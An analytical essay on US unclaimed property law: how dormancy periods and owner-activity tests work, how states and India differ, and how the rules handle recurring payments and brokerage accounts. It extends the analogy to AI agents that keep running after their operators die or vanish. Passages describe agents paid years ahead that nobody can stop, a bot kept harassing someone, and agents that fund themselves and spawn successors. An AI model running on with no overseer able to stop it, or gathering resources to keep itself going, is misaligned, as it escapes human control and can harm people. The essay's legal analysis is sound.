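# Unclaimed property law's owner-activity test and AI agents without an operator

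## How the law presumes that an owner has gone, and why AI agents raise the same question

Banks, brokers, insurers and many other businesses in the United States hold money, securities and other property that belongs to someone else. Some owners die, move without leaving an address or forget about the property, and the business often cannot tell which has happened. Under state unclaimed property law, when an owner has shown no sign of interest for a fixed number of years, the business must hand the property to the state, which keeps it for the owner to claim.

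Many of these rules distinguish an owner's own actions from automatic account activity. An investor who places an order shows that she knows about her account, but a dividend that her broker reinvests under an old instruction does not show that she is still there. AI agents, programs that can work for long stretches without supervision, raise a similar problem for anyone who deals with them, because an agent may look equally active whether or not it still has a human operator.

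### From the holder's records to the state's custody

Every state has some form of unclaimed property law, and many follow a model text. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft legislation, wrote the latest model, the *Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act* (2016) (the uniform act). The procedure it sets out is commonly called custodial escheat.

1. A business, the "holder", has property that it owes to someone else. The person whose name appears in its records is the "apparent owner". The records govern even when they are out of date: if the owner has passed the property on without telling the holder, the holder need not trace the new owner.
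2. A dormancy period runs, from one to 15 years depending on the kind of property. An indication of interest, meaning an act or communication that the law accepts as showing that the owner knows of the property, restarts it.
3. The holder tries to notify the apparent owner.
4. If the period ends in silence, the law presumes the property abandoned. The holder reports it and delivers it to the state of the owner's last known address or, if the records show no address, to the state where the holder is incorporated. The Supreme Court fixed that order in *Texas v. New Jersey* (1965).
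5. The state keeps the property indefinitely as custodian. Title stays with the owner, who can come forward and claim it, as can her heirs. The state may sell the property in the meantime, in which case the buyer owns it and the owner claims the value.

The presumption is therefore provisional, and the act tries to limit the harm from mistakes. If the law wrongly presumes that a living owner is gone, she loses possession of her property but keeps title to it, and the state indemnifies the holder for having delivered it.

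Getting property back can be slow. The Uniform Law Commission describes a Swedish-born widow in Florida who died without a will. Nobody looked for relatives in Sweden, and the state took the proceeds of her house. When her heirs came forward, the administrator refused to pay them, even though the probate court had recognised them. Much property is never returned. By one estimate, the states together held more than $40 billion in 2011, and some spend the part they expect nobody to claim. A state that gains from the presumption that owners have gone has some reason to prefer a short dormancy period, though the drafters insist that revenue should be a by-product of the law and not its purpose.

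### Silence in place of intent

People often confuse custodial escheat with two older doctrines. Under the common law, property counts as abandoned only if the owner meant to give it up. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of a wallet left behind in a restaurant. The restaurant keeps the wallet for the owner and generally can't become its owner without evidence of intent to abandon it. That evidence may come from the condition of the property or from failed efforts to find the owner. This test would hardly ever reach a forgotten savings account, because a person who has forgotten an account has formed no intention about it.

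The other doctrine is escheat in the strict sense, where the state takes title and owes nothing to anyone. It comes from English feudal law, under which land went back to the Crown when a tenant died without an heir or committed a felony. Today it applies when someone dies without a will or any heirs under state law. The difference between custody and title mattered in 2012, when a federal appeals court held that New Jersey could not take unclaimed United States savings bonds into custody because the federal Treasury already held that money for the bondholders. But the court observed that the Treasury does recognise a state that has acquired title to the bonds by escheat.

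Custodial escheat requires no proof that the owner wanted to be rid of the property or that she is dead. It requires only that the period has run and that the records show no indication of interest.

### How long the silence must last

The uniform acts have shortened the general dormancy period, which applies to property without a rule of its own. The 1981 act cut it from seven years to five, and the 2016 act sets it at three. The commission's 2016 comments date the cut to three years to 1995, but the *Uniform Unclaimed Property Act (1995)*, issued under the commission's other name, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, kept five years for "all other property" and set three for certain kinds, including retirement accounts.

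| Kind of property | 1995 text (years) | 2016 text (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler's check | 15 | 15 |
| Money order | 7 | 7 |
| Bank deposit | 5 | 3 |
| Shares | 5 | 3 |
| Sum due on a matured life insurance policy | 3 | 3 |
| Unpaid wages | 1 | 1 |
| Property without a rule of its own | 5 | 3 |

States adopt the uniform acts with changes, and in 2016 fourteen jurisdictions, including California, New York, Texas and Delaware, had their own laws instead. The event that starts the dormancy period also varies. For shares, the period under the 2016 uniform act starts when mail is returned undelivered, not when the owner last acted.

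The 1995 drafters explained some of the periods. They said that statistics supported 15 years for traveler's checks, and they set one year for wages because the chance of finding the owner of a payroll check drops materially after that. A shorter period catches more owners who are merely inactive, but it also gives the state a better chance of finding those who have lost track of their money.

### What the evidence has to show

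The Uniform Law Commission explains in its comments that the 2016 revision was meant to "expand and liberalize" the ways in which an owner can show continuing interest, and that these indications of interest must be verifiable so that they are evidence that the owner is aware of the property. The owner must know that the property exists, and the records must support this, but she does not have to use the property or manage it well.

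That knowledge must also concern the property in question. The 1981 act exempted certain property at a bank from the presumption of abandonment if the same customer had other property there that was not presumed abandoned. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws dropped the exemption in 1995 because an owner who knows of some of her property does not necessarily know of all of it. The same reasoning would apply to a developer who works on one program every day but has forgotten another on the same hosting account.

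### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions over time, with its own access to tools and accounts. A typical agent depends on four things. The first is the model, which turns a goal into a series of steps. It is often a large language model that a company runs on its own servers and charges for by use. The second is a schedule that starts the program automatically every hour or every night. The third is a set of credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) for mailboxes, databases or trading accounts. The fourth is a means of payment, such as a card on file, a prepaid balance or a cryptocurrency wallet. Once all four are in place, the agent can run until the money runs out or something breaks.

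The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent, can direct or stop it, and answers for it. An operator-less agent keeps running although no operator directs it and nobody can reach one to stop it. The term implies nothing about how capable the software is. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by contrast, uses "self-sovereign agent" for a system that can acquire and spend its own resources and keep itself going without ongoing human participation. Such a system may still have an attentive owner, and even a simple program may have none. Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter that collects articles from the web, mails them to subscribers and takes their payments. He points out that losing the record of who owns it would not make the newsletter stop.

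*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents on blockchains, lists three ways an agent can lose its operator: the operator dies, loses the cryptographic keys that control the agent, or is a decentralized autonomous organization (a body whose members govern it by votes on a blockchain) whose members stop participating. An operator can also lose interest. The legal criterion of awareness would treat these cases differently. An operator who has lost her keys knows that the agent exists but cannot control it, while one who has lost interest could quickly stop it if someone reminded her. Evidence that an operator knows about her agent might therefore have to come with evidence that she can still control it, which unclaimed property law does not ask of a bank customer.

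In the October 2024 podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, named three traits of agents: they work out their own steps towards a general goal, they act on the world outside the chat window, and people can set them going and forget them. He said that a service that needs regular payment has a natural checkpoint, and that the subscription leaves a trail back to the user. But somebody could buy ten years of computing in advance and walk away, and the program would carry on unchanged even though whoever started it "might be long gone". He imagined a person who spends $500 on a bot to make someone's life miserable online and later forgets the grudge.

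One of his remedies came from internet routing, where each packet of data has a "time to live" and a router discards it after a set number of hops. An agent would likewise pause after a set number of steps until a human revived it. This is blunter than a dormancy period because it counts the agent's steps whether or not the operator has been in touch, so it would interrupt well-supervised agents too.

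The technical conditions for what Zittrain described now exist, at least on a small scale. Hu and Fangting point to Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep and produce successor agents. Hu and Fangting do not report any agent that has outlived its owner. Fagan writes that ownerless algorithms are not a significant problem today, since owners typically identify themselves and take the profits. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence either way, because outsiders have little to notice if nothing about an agent changes when its operator disappears.

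### Telling the agent's activity from the operator's

The holder's counterpart would be a company that deals with the agent, whether the server host, the model provider, the payment firm, or a website where the agent posts. The question is whether that company can tell the agent's activity from its operator's, using records it has or could reasonably keep. Applying the legal test this way is an analogy, not a statement of existing law. The uniform act does count virtual currency as property, so its ordinary rules might cover a balance that an exchange owes to a missing operator, but they would not resolve any question about the program that has been spending the money.

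A bank can mark a dividend reinvestment or a monthly transfer as automatic because it carries out the transaction itself. A host sees only that a request has arrived with a valid key. Both the operator and the agent have that key, so it doesn't show which of them sent the request.

A search of preprints found no work that applies the owner-activity test to AI agents, though the search was narrow and may have missed an attempt in a law review or practitioners' bulletin. The two closest works take other approaches. Fagan divides cases by whether the AI system can be traced to a creator. If it can, he would generally assign it to that creator under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. If it can't, he would in most cases give ownership to the first party to take control of it, with bounties where doing so would not otherwise be worth the effort. But traceability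 doesn't establish whether an owner is active, since the person named in a hosting contract may be dead and an anonymous agent may have an operator who adjusts it every morning.

Hu and Fangting rely on proof of death. In their fictional technical standard, dated 2035, this proof opens a period in which a chosen heir can claim the agent. If no heir does, a community votes on a new owner, and if the vote fails, the agent "escheats" to a commons. They acknowledge that a thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and have her agents transferred before she hears of it. Custodial escheat would be less exposed to this fraud because the state only keeps the property and the owner can reclaim it. Hu and Fangting also list a dead-man switch, which acts when a person fails to check in, as a possible source of proof. This is close to a dormancy period, but they do not say what would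 count as checking in, whereas the uniform act lists what counts as an indication of interest in a bank account.

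## A bank account kept moving by recurring payments

That list is section 210(b) of the uniform act, and it is hardest to apply to an account whose transactions never stop. Suppose a woman has $12,000 in a savings account. On 1 March 2022 she instructs her bank to send $200 to a charity on the first of every month, beginning in April. She logs in for the last time on 10 June 2022 and dies in January 2023. Nobody tells the bank, so the transfers continue. Under the uniform act, each transfer counts as a sign of her interest, so the dormancy period starts again every month. Illinois, which adopted the act with changes, counts only her own acts, so the period there has been running since June 2022.

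### What section 210(b) counts

The Uniform Law Commission lists seven indications of interest.

1. A record that the owner sends to the holder about the property or the account. It may be on paper or electronic, so an email is enough.
2. A spoken communication, provided that the holder makes a record of it at the time and keeps it.
3. Presentment of a check for a dividend, interest or another distribution, or evidence that the owner received such a payment electronically.
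4. Activity that the owner directs in the account. This covers looking at the account, and an order to change the amount or type of property in it.
5. A deposit into or withdrawal from an account at a financial organization. An automatic deposit or withdrawal counts if the owner authorized it earlier, but automatic reinvestment of dividends or interest does not.
6. Payment of an insurance premium, with a limit for policies that pay their own premiums.
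7. Any other action that reasonably demonstrates to the holder that the owner knows the property exists.

When the owner writes to the bank, telephones it or logs in, she is acting at that time, and the catch-all at the end also requires an action that shows she knows of the account. An automatic transfer is different because it shows only that she knew of the account when she authorized the transfer, which may have been many years ago, but it still counts under the act.

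The commission does not explain in its comments why an automatic transfer counts when automatic reinvestment does not. One possible reason is that a deposit or withdrawal connects the account to somebody outside it. A landlord who receives rent every month might notice if the owner disappeared, whereas reinvested interest never leaves the holder's books. The rule on dividends fits this explanation, since an electronic dividend payment counts if there is evidence that the owner received it, but a reinvested dividend does not. The explanation is weaker for a gift to a large charity, which is unlikely to ask after one donor among thousands, and it fails for a transfer between two of the owner's own accounts.

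The item is also loosely drafted. It requires the owner's authorization only for automatic deposits and withdrawals, so, read literally, it would cover a deposit by a stranger. The main argument against that reading is that section 210(b) opens by requiring an indication of the owner's interest.

The act is stricter about time deposits, which a customer leaves with the bank for a fixed term and which often renew automatically. The three-year dormancy period starts at the end of the first term, unless the owner consented to the renewal in a record on file at or about the time it happened. If a depositor agreed to automatic renewal only when she opened the account, later renewals therefore don't count as owner activity, while a monthly transfer that a depositor ordered once counts every month. Both depositors gave a single instruction that the bank keeps carrying out, and it is hard to see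 why the law should treat them differently.

### Illinois and Iowa require a fresh act

Illinois rewrote the item on deposits and withdrawals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Indication of apparent owner interest in property* makes an exception for reinvestment and for any recurring debit or credit that the owner authorized earlier and that goes through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network American banks use for payroll deposits, bill payments and similar transfers. Alone, this exception could miss automatic transfers between two accounts at the same bank, which need not use that network. The state treasurer's rule 760.300 (Illinois General Assembly, *Apparent Owner Interest*) covers those transfers by excluding automatic transactions in general.

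The treasurer's examples of activity that does not count include automatic payments and distributions, system conversions, and automatic portfolio rebalancing, in which software buys and sells investments to restore a mix the owner chose earlier. It also does not count when the holder credits a dividend, posts a fee or mails a statement. The examples of owner-initiated activity include depositing or withdrawing money, discussing the account with the bank, changing the account profile and logging in. The holder must keep a record of all such activity.

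The last entry on the Illinois treasurer's list of owner-initiated activity is the initial authorization of automatic payments or distributions. The instruction of 1 March 2022 therefore counts as an act of the owner on that day, but the payments the bank makes under it do not count.

The Iowa Legislature's *Definitions* apply a more general test and reach a similar result. An indication of interest is an action which shows that the owner is aware of the property and does not want it presumed abandoned. The examples show that ordinary acts satisfy both conditions: a deposit the owner makes herself, a change of address, a documented conversation, or an online balance inquiry for which she has authenticated her identity. Recurring ACH transfers and automated postings do not qualify, and neither does any other action that the owner does not initiate or that requires no direct response from her.

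That residual clause makes the Iowa test easy to apply to transactions the drafters didn't anticipate. Suppose a bank texts a customer that a payment will go out on Friday unless she cancels it. If she does nothing and the money leaves, the payment should not count, because no response was necessary. If the bank instead holds the payment until she replies, and she does, her reply should count, even though the ledger entry would be the same.

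### Wisconsin and Delaware

Wisconsin accepts more indications of an owner's interest than the uniform act does. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Amendment 1, to Assembly Bill 325* (2021), offered by Senator Petrowski, proposed replacing three lines of the bill with five items for financial organizations. All five are in the statute, as reproduced in Justia's *Indication of apparent owner interest in property* (2023). One covers deposits and withdrawals that the owner authorized earlier. Others cover the owner's written communications with the bank and dealings with it through other accounts and loans.

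Under the fifth item, a letter from the bank counts as an indication of the owner's interest if it is not returned and the bank keeps a record of returned mail, even if the owner does nothing. In the example, the account could escape the presumption of abandonment in Wisconsin even without the monthly transfers, as long as whoever lives in the dead woman's house does not send back the bank's statements. Illinois and Iowa expressly refuse to infer an owner's interest from unreturned mail.

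Delaware is harder to classify because its statute, in the copy that CounselStack publishes, has no item on deposits and withdrawals. The statute counts activity that the owner directs, including a direction to increase or decrease the account balance. The owner gives such a direction when she sets up a standing authorization, but the wording leaves open whether each later transfer is also activity that she directs. For accounts that automatically receive or reinvest dividends, Delaware treats a tax form as an indication of interest if the holder mails it and the post office does not return it.

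| | Transfer under an old authorization | Activity in another account of the same owner | Mail that does not come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | Counts | Not listed | Not listed |
| Wisconsin | Counts | Counts if the mailing address is the same | Counts if the bank records returned mail |
| Delaware | Not mentioned | Counts for all her accounts with the holder | A tax form counts for certain dividend accounts |
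| Illinois | Does not count, though the first authorization does | Counts if the mailing address is the same | Does not count |
| Iowa | Does not count | Not mentioned in the definition | Does not count |

### When one account keeps another alive

The 1995 drafters rejected the assumption that a customer who knows of one account knows of the others. Illinois, Wisconsin and Delaware accept it to varying degrees. Delaware has the simplest rule, under which an indication of interest in one account extends to every account the owner has with that holder. Illinois and Wisconsin require the bank's records to show the same mailing address for both accounts. This makes it more likely that statements for the forgotten account reach someone who is clearly dealing with the bank.

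Sovos, a company that sells compliance services to holders, calls the practice "attribution". It reports that some states allow it in statutes, others in regulations or manuals, and some have agreed to it through the outside auditors who examine holders. Sovos recommends it partly because it may improve the customer's experience. A bank also has its own interest in the practice, since it keeps any deposit it does not have to hand over.

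Linked-account rules can weaken the exclusion of automatic activity. In Illinois a customer can preserve an inactive account through "any other relationship" with the bank, including the payment of amounts due on a loan, and the legislature did not repeat the exception for recurring payments in that provision. A monthly debit from a savings account to a car loan at the same bank would not count as a withdrawal, but as a loan payment it might preserve the savings account. The treasurer's general exclusion of automatic transactions suggests otherwise, so a cautious holder would probably not rely on the loan. Wisconsin's wording more easily allows an automatic payment to preserve another account, because any deposit into or withdrawal from one account counts for another at the same address. A single standing authorization could then keep several forgotten accounts from being turned over to the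 state.

Illinois also has an exception for payroll cards, onto which an employer loads wages. A recurring ACH credit to one of these cards counts as an indication of interest if the worker authorized it. The likely reason is that an employer normally stops paying somebody who no longer comes to work, so a wage credit is decent evidence that the worker was recently alive and employed, even though the payment is automatic. A monthly transfer from the worker's own savings would not be evidence of either. The exception also matters more for these cards than it would for a bank account, because the dormancy period for a payroll card in Illinois is one year, compared with three under the uniform act. A worker who let her wages build up could easily leave a card alone for a year.

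The exception does not apply if the card's issuer charges inactivity fees. An issuer therefore cannot collect a fee because the card is inactive and then treat it as active when the state asks for the balance.

### When the law presumes the account abandoned

Section 210(a) of the uniform act starts the three-year dormancy period for a savings deposit at the later of the owner's latest indication of interest and the date the law presumes the property abandoned. The second date is circular, because the presumption arises only when the period ends. The workable reading is that three years must pass after the owner's latest indication of interest.

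The transfer to the charity on 1 October 2026 is such an indication, so the earliest possible date of presumed abandonment moves to 1 October 2029. The transfer on 1 November moves it back another month. As long as the transfers continue, the account is not presumed abandoned. If the account earned no interest and paid no fees, the sixtieth transfer would empty it on 1 March 2027. The three-year period could then end on 1 March 2030, but the account would have no money left for the state to keep or the heirs to claim.

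Arguably, the law presumes the account abandoned earlier, on 1 January 2026, because section 210 refers to indications of interest "by the apparent owner" and a dead woman cannot give one. The last transfer that counts would then be the one on 1 January 2023. But the commission wrote no rule about death for ordinary bank deposits, though it did for life insurance and retirement accounts. A bank that had not heard of the death would have no reason to stop counting the transfers.

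The Illinois General Assembly's *When property presumed abandoned* sets a three-year period for savings deposits, starting from the owner's last indication of interest. For most property, a dead owner cannot indicate interest, and the owner's death shortens any period longer than two years to two years.

1. The authorization of 1 March 2022 counts. Three years from then would end on 1 March 2025.
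2. The login of 10 June 2022 counts too and is later, which moves the date to 10 June 2025.
3. The monthly transfers do not count, so the date stays where it is.
4. The owner has died, so the period is two years from her login. The law presumes the account abandoned on 10 June 2024.

The two years run from her last act, not from her death, so the presumption arises about 17 months after she died. If she had lived until September 2024, it would have arisen while she was still alive. By 10 June 2024 the bank has made 27 transfers, 17 of them since she died, and $6,600 remains. Under the uniform act, all $12,000 goes to the charity, including $10,000 that the bank pays out after her death.

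The bank may well miss the Illinois date. Under the treasurer's rule on dead owners, the Illinois General Assembly's *Deceased Owner*, unclaimed property law imposes no new duty on holders to find out whether customers have died, although other laws may. A bank that didn't know of the death would calculate the date as 10 June 2025, and it would owe no interest or penalty for the resulting delay. An executor or heir who contacted the bank in time could prevent the presumption of abandonment, because activity by people with a right to the property counts once the owner is dead.

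Such cases do occur. Computershare's guide *Four Ways To Stop Escheatment Before It Happens* warns financial organizations to look out for dead customers who appear to be active. It explains that relatives often do not know about an account or overlook it when they settle the estate.

### How banks put the distinction into their records

A bank with millions of accounts cannot judge each one by hand, so its software stores the date of the customer's last activity or contact and counts forward from it. In the manual for one such system, GOLDPoint Systems' *Escheatment Notices (FPSDR073)*, an account becomes dormant once a number of months set by the institution has passed since the last customer contact date. The legal question is then which events are allowed to change that date.

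Much of this depends on the transaction code that marks each account entry's type, such as a cash withdrawal, an ACH debit or a fee. The bank decides which codes update the account's last-activity date. Andrews, a consultant at Sovos, advises holders to let only codes for owner-generated activity update it. If the code for monthly interest updates the date, no savings account that earns interest will ever become dormant in the bank's system. A telephone call has no transaction code, so the uniform act accepts a call only if the holder makes a record of it at the time.

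Codes alone do not establish whether a recurring payment initiated by someone else counts as owner activity. The code on a merchant's ACH debit may show only the kind of payment, not whether the customer has just bought something or signed up for a subscription five years ago. The bank also needs different rules for customers in different states, since the same debit would update the last-activity date for an owner in Wisconsin but not for one in Illinois.

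Walsh and colleagues tried to automate this decision in a patent application, IPIQ's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems for Managing Big Data for Abandoned Property Compliance* (2021). A patent examiner later quoted their method at length in a decision on another application, which appears in IP Author's *Systems and Methods for Asset Escheatment Prevention*. The software compares a day's or a week's electronic transactions with the account's history and uses machine learning to label each one as recurring or one-time-only. It separates the first occurrence of a customer-scheduled payment from later ones, because some states treat the first as non-recurring. It applies the rules of the owner's state, updates the date of last activity and shows compliance staff which transactions it considered. Another component tracks the dates and can start the transfer to the state when the period ends.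 The software can also use a date of last contact for states that accept an online balance check or a telephone call.

The weakness of this approach is that repetition is only a proxy for the owner activity that the law requires. A tenant who enters the same rent payment by hand every month is acting each time, but her payments look like a standing authorization. Automatic electricity payments vary with the weather and may look like separate decisions. The first error would harm a living owner, because the bank could record her account as dormant while she was using it. The second could keep a dead owner's account active.

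Wells Fargo had filed the application under examination in December 2023, for a different method. The bank's software would detect that an account was in its dormancy period and ask the owner to authenticate herself. Once she confirmed, it would carry out a transaction for her, such as a transfer, to produce owner-generated activity. In a first, non-final decision, the examiner rejected all 20 claims because they described an abstract idea and because Walsh and colleagues had anticipated them. The owner's authenticated reply already shows that she knows of the account, so it is hard to see what the automatic transaction would add under Iowa's definition.

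### India restricts the account before it moves the money

India applies the same distinction to two time limits. The Reserve Bank of India's *Inoperative Accounts/Unclaimed Deposits in Banks* (2024) divides transactions into customer-induced and bank-induced. A savings or current account becomes "inoperative" after more than two years without a customer-induced transaction. After ten years without operation, the bank must transfer the balance to the Depositor Education and Awareness Fund, which the Reserve Bank maintains.

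The Reserve Bank of India's *Inoperative Accounts/Unclaimed Deposits in Banks* (2025) has since amended the rules on how customers reactivate accounts. In November 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued consolidated directions on business conduct for commercial banks, which it last updated on 1 October 2026. It also issued parallel directions for other kinds of bank. Those for local area banks still define customer-induced and bank-induced transactions, according to TaxGuru's *Reserve Bank of India (Local Area Banks* (2025).

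Under the 2024 instructions, customer-induced transactions include many that the customer does not make herself. The Reserve Bank expressly counts payments under standing instructions, even if nothing else happens in the account, and automatic renewals of a term deposit. Its examples also include dividends, tax refunds, road tolls, government benefits, and credits and debits through the national clearing system for bulk payments. The much shorter list of bank-induced transactions consists of the bank's charges, taxes it deducts, and interest on savings accounts. In practice, the Indian test is whether the bank produced the transaction under its own policy. A tax refund can therefore keep an account operative even if the owner neither requested it nor knows that it arrived.

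In other respects India is stricter than the American states. The bank must judge each account separately, even if the customer uses another one every day. After a year without customer-induced transactions, the bank must warn the owner. If she replies with a reason for not using the account, it stays operative for only one more year, during which she must use it. Under the uniform act, her letter would restart the whole dormancy period.

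Once an account is inoperative, the bank must refuse all debits until the customer reactivates it by proving her identity again. The money stays at the bank and keeps earning interest, and the bank may not charge for reactivation or penalize a low balance. The bank must try to contact the owner every quarter and, if it cannot trace her, approach her nominee or the person who introduced her to the bank. A second officer must approve each reactivation, and the bank must then monitor the account's transactions for at least six months without telling the customer or the staff who handle the account.

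The Reserve Bank says these accounts are separated to reduce fraud. A thief or dishonest employee can easily target an account that nobody watches, and blocking withdrawals protects the owner, or her heirs if she has died. A mistake at this stage is also easy to correct. A living owner proves her identity, and the bank has three working days from her complete application to process it. That makes a period of only two years easier to justify, while the more disruptive step waits until the tenth year.

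In the example, however, this protection never takes effect because the monthly gift counts as customer-induced. The account stays operative, and the bank keeps paying until the money runs out. If the woman had given no standing instruction and received no other payments, her login on 10 June 2022 would have kept the account operative until June 2024. The bank would then have blocked withdrawals about eight years before it had to transfer the balance.

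### A present wish or a past one

The best argument for counting recurring payments as owner activity is that a standing authorization expresses the owner's will until she withdraws it. She gave it so that she would not have to act every month, and it would be odd for the law to then hold her inactivity against her. Because she could cancel at any time, leaving the authorization in place may itself be a choice. Wrongly presuming the account abandoned could also hurt her more than it would hurt the owner of an idle account, because it might interrupt her rent or insurance payments.

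But the payments look the same whether or not the owner is there to cancel them. The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if she is present than if she is gone. Suppose that after a year of silence the odds are 9 to 1 that she is alive and aware of the account, and that the next transfer has a 99 percent chance of going through if she is and a 97 percent chance if she is not, since an executor might have stopped it. The transfer multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, which raises them to roughly 9.2 to 1. If a living owner has a 50 percent chance of logging in during the year, and somebody with a dead owner's password has a 1 percent chance, a login multiplies the odds by 50 and raises them to 450 to 1. These figures are invented, but a login would be much stronger evidence than a transfer under any reasonable choice of numbers.

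The second argument is stronger on whether the owner is still there. The first is mainly about the harm a mistake would cause, which can be reduced in other ways. A living customer in Illinois can stop the process with a short reply to the holder's notice. The heirs in the example get no comparable warning under the uniform act, because the bank sees no reason to look for them. But if many living owners never read their notices, the Illinois rule will interrupt payments they still want.

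An AI agent's nearest equivalent to a standing authorization is its schedule. If a hosting company followed the uniform act's approach, it would count every scheduled run as a sign of the operator, so an agent whose operator had died would still appear to have one until its money ran out. If the company followed Illinois's approach, it would count the day the operator set the schedule and then wait for her to act again. Software that looks for repetition would do little to help the company recognize that later act. A monthly gift is the same each time, but an agent may do something different on every run, and the software would misclassify many of those actions as new decisions by the operator.

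## A brokerage account whose owner is alive and silent

The bank customer who gave to charity every month had died, but her account still looked active. Investment accounts can produce the opposite mistake, where a living owner seems to have abandoned her account. Suppose that on 3 May 2021 a woman of 45 buys $20,000 of shares through an online broker. She tells the broker to reinvest her dividends and plans to leave the shares alone until she retires. She never logs in again, but she stays at the same address and reads the quarterly statements the broker mails her, which don't call for a reply.

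Whether the law presumes her shares abandoned depends on what starts the dormancy period. Under an inactivity standard, it starts at the owner's last indication of interest, so a three-year period would end on 3 May 2024. Her reinvested dividends would not restart it under the uniform act's list of such indications. Under a returned-mail standard, the period starts only when the post office returns the broker's letters undelivered. Her letters are delivered, so the period never starts, even if she does nothing until 2041.

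### Two returned letters under section 208

Section 208 of the uniform act uses returned mail to determine when the dormancy period for securities starts, which the Uniform Law Commission says the 1995 act had not made clear. If the broker communicates by first-class mail, the three-year period starts when the post office returns a second consecutive letter. The broker has 30 days after the first letter comes back to send the second. If the broker takes longer, the period starts on the day the first letter came back, so the broker cannot postpone it by delaying.

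Many investors receive no paper at all. For a broker that does not use first-class mail, section 208 sets out a different procedure.

1. Within two years of the owner's last indication of interest, the broker e-mails her to confirm that she is still interested in the security. In the example, the deadline is 3 May 2023.
2. The broker waits 30 days for a reply. If none comes, it must promptly write to her by first-class mail. It must also do so if it has no working e-mail address for her or learns that the message did not reach her.
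3. If the post office returns that letter, the three-year period starts on the day it comes back.

Suppose the broker e-mails the investor on 2 May 2023 and hears nothing by 1 June. The broker must then post her a letter, which comes back on 20 June because she has moved. The law presumes her shares abandoned three years later, on 20 June 2026. If the letter had reached her and she had thrown it away, the three-year period would not have started, even though she never answered the e-mail.

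Paperless owners get less protection in one respect, because a single returned letter starts their dormancy period. But once a letter has arrived, section 208 does not require the broker to write again, so an owner who dies the following year could go unnoticed for decades.

The commission explains in its comments that making section 208 "subject to" section 210 does not also require the owner to stay active. An owner's activity can rebut the presumption of abandonment, but inactivity is not an additional ground for it. An investor who moves without telling her broker can therefore protect her shares by logging in.

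States that follow section 208 differ on the length of the period. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *When security presumed abandoned* keeps it at three years, while the Idaho Legislature's *When security presumed abandoned* sets it at five.

### Illinois and Florida use both standards

Illinois combines the two standards. The Illinois General Assembly's *When security presumed abandoned* presumes a security abandoned three years after a letter to the owner comes back or five years after the owner's last indication of interest, whichever is earlier. One returned letter starts the three-year period, but if the broker resends it within a month, the period starts when the second letter comes back.

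For the investor in the example, the five years ended on 3 May 2026, although every statement had reached her. Returned mail could only have made that date earlier, and only if it came back within two years of her last login. A letter returned on 1 September 2022 would have moved the date to 1 September 2025, but a letter returned in June 2023 would have had no effect, because three years from then is later than May 2026.

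Florida changed its law twice in two years. According to the Investment Company Institute's *States Should Not Mistake Long-Term Investing for Abandonment* (2026), the state moved from a returned-communication standard to an inactivity standard in 2024, after which it received more than $1 billion in additional assets. In June 2026 the governor signed a law that combines returned communications with a ten-year period for showing interest. Secure website visits, mobile app use and replies to account notices all count as showing interest. Under a ten-year period, a state could not treat the investor's silence as abandonment before May 2031.

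The institute (ICI), a trade group for asset managers, writes that much of the $1 billion moved "prematurely", but gives no breakdown. The total must include some owners who had died or had forgotten their shares, and a returned-mail standard would have missed those whose mail was still being delivered. The figure suggests that the choice of standard matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how many satisfied investors lost their accounts.

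### California argues over what its law already requires

In California even the present rule is in dispute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State bill targets abandoned funds. When can California seize your forgotten stocks?* (2026), the law treats securities as abandoned if the owner has not logged in or otherwise shown an interest for three years. ICI maintains that the law already requires mail to the owner to be returned before securities count as abandoned. It sued the office of the state controller, Malia Cohen, in 2021. In 2024 a judge ordered the two sides to reach an agreement, but they had not done so by late August 2026.

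Each side has backed a bill. ICI's would have added a returned-mail requirement to the law, but it died in a Senate committee in August. The committee's staff estimated that the bill could cost the state's general fund up to $735 million in the short term, while ICI said the effect would be negligible. If the staff are right, the state budget depends on taking many shares from people whose mail still arrives, but if ICI is right, California takes few such shares and its present practice does less harm than the campaign against it suggests.

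Cohen's bill, AB 1447, would make the owner's failure to respond to a notice part of the test. Her office argues that the state should not treat an owner as found "merely because the mail was not returned". This objection to the returned-mail standard is fair, because a tenant, a relative or a new owner of the house may accept the investor's letters for years without forwarding them. But an unanswered letter is also weak evidence that the investor is gone, because a satisfied investor may see no reason to answer.

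### The letter before the transfer

Under the uniform act, the holder must warn the owner by first-class mail between 60 and 180 days before it files its report. This applies if the property is worth at least $50 and the holder has a usable address for the owner that its records do not show to be invalid. An owner who has agreed to e-mail should receive the notice by both mail and e-mail.

The notice is headed with a warning that the state may take custody of her property unless she makes contact within 30 days. It must also describe the property, give its value if that is fixed, explain how to stop the transfer and say that the state may sell anything other than cash. The commission notes that the act no longer requires holders to make other efforts to find the owner.

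If a state used these notice rules with a three-year inactivity standard, the broker in the example would have to report the shares before 1 November 2024. If it filed on 31 October, it would have to send the letter between 4 May and 1 September. The investor could keep her shares by telephoning the broker, if the broker recorded the call.

The notice protects owners best under an inactivity standard, because the letter can go to a valid address. Under a returned-mail standard, the broker usually knows the address is bad, and the act does not require it to mail a letter there. The case for an inactivity standard depends heavily on whether living owners open the notice and believe it. An investor who has learned to ignore urgent messages about her money may well throw the notice away.

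### When the state sells the shares

A mistake about a bank deposit leaves the owner with some lost interest and some paperwork, but she can lose much more if the mistake is about shares, because the state may sell them before she finds out. Under the uniform act, the state cannot sell until it has held the shares for three years and notified the owner. If it sells within six years of receiving them, an owner who claims within that period can have either replacement shares or their current market value, as the state chooses. If she claims later and the state has sold the shares, she gets only the net proceeds and any dividends and other income that had accrued by the sale.

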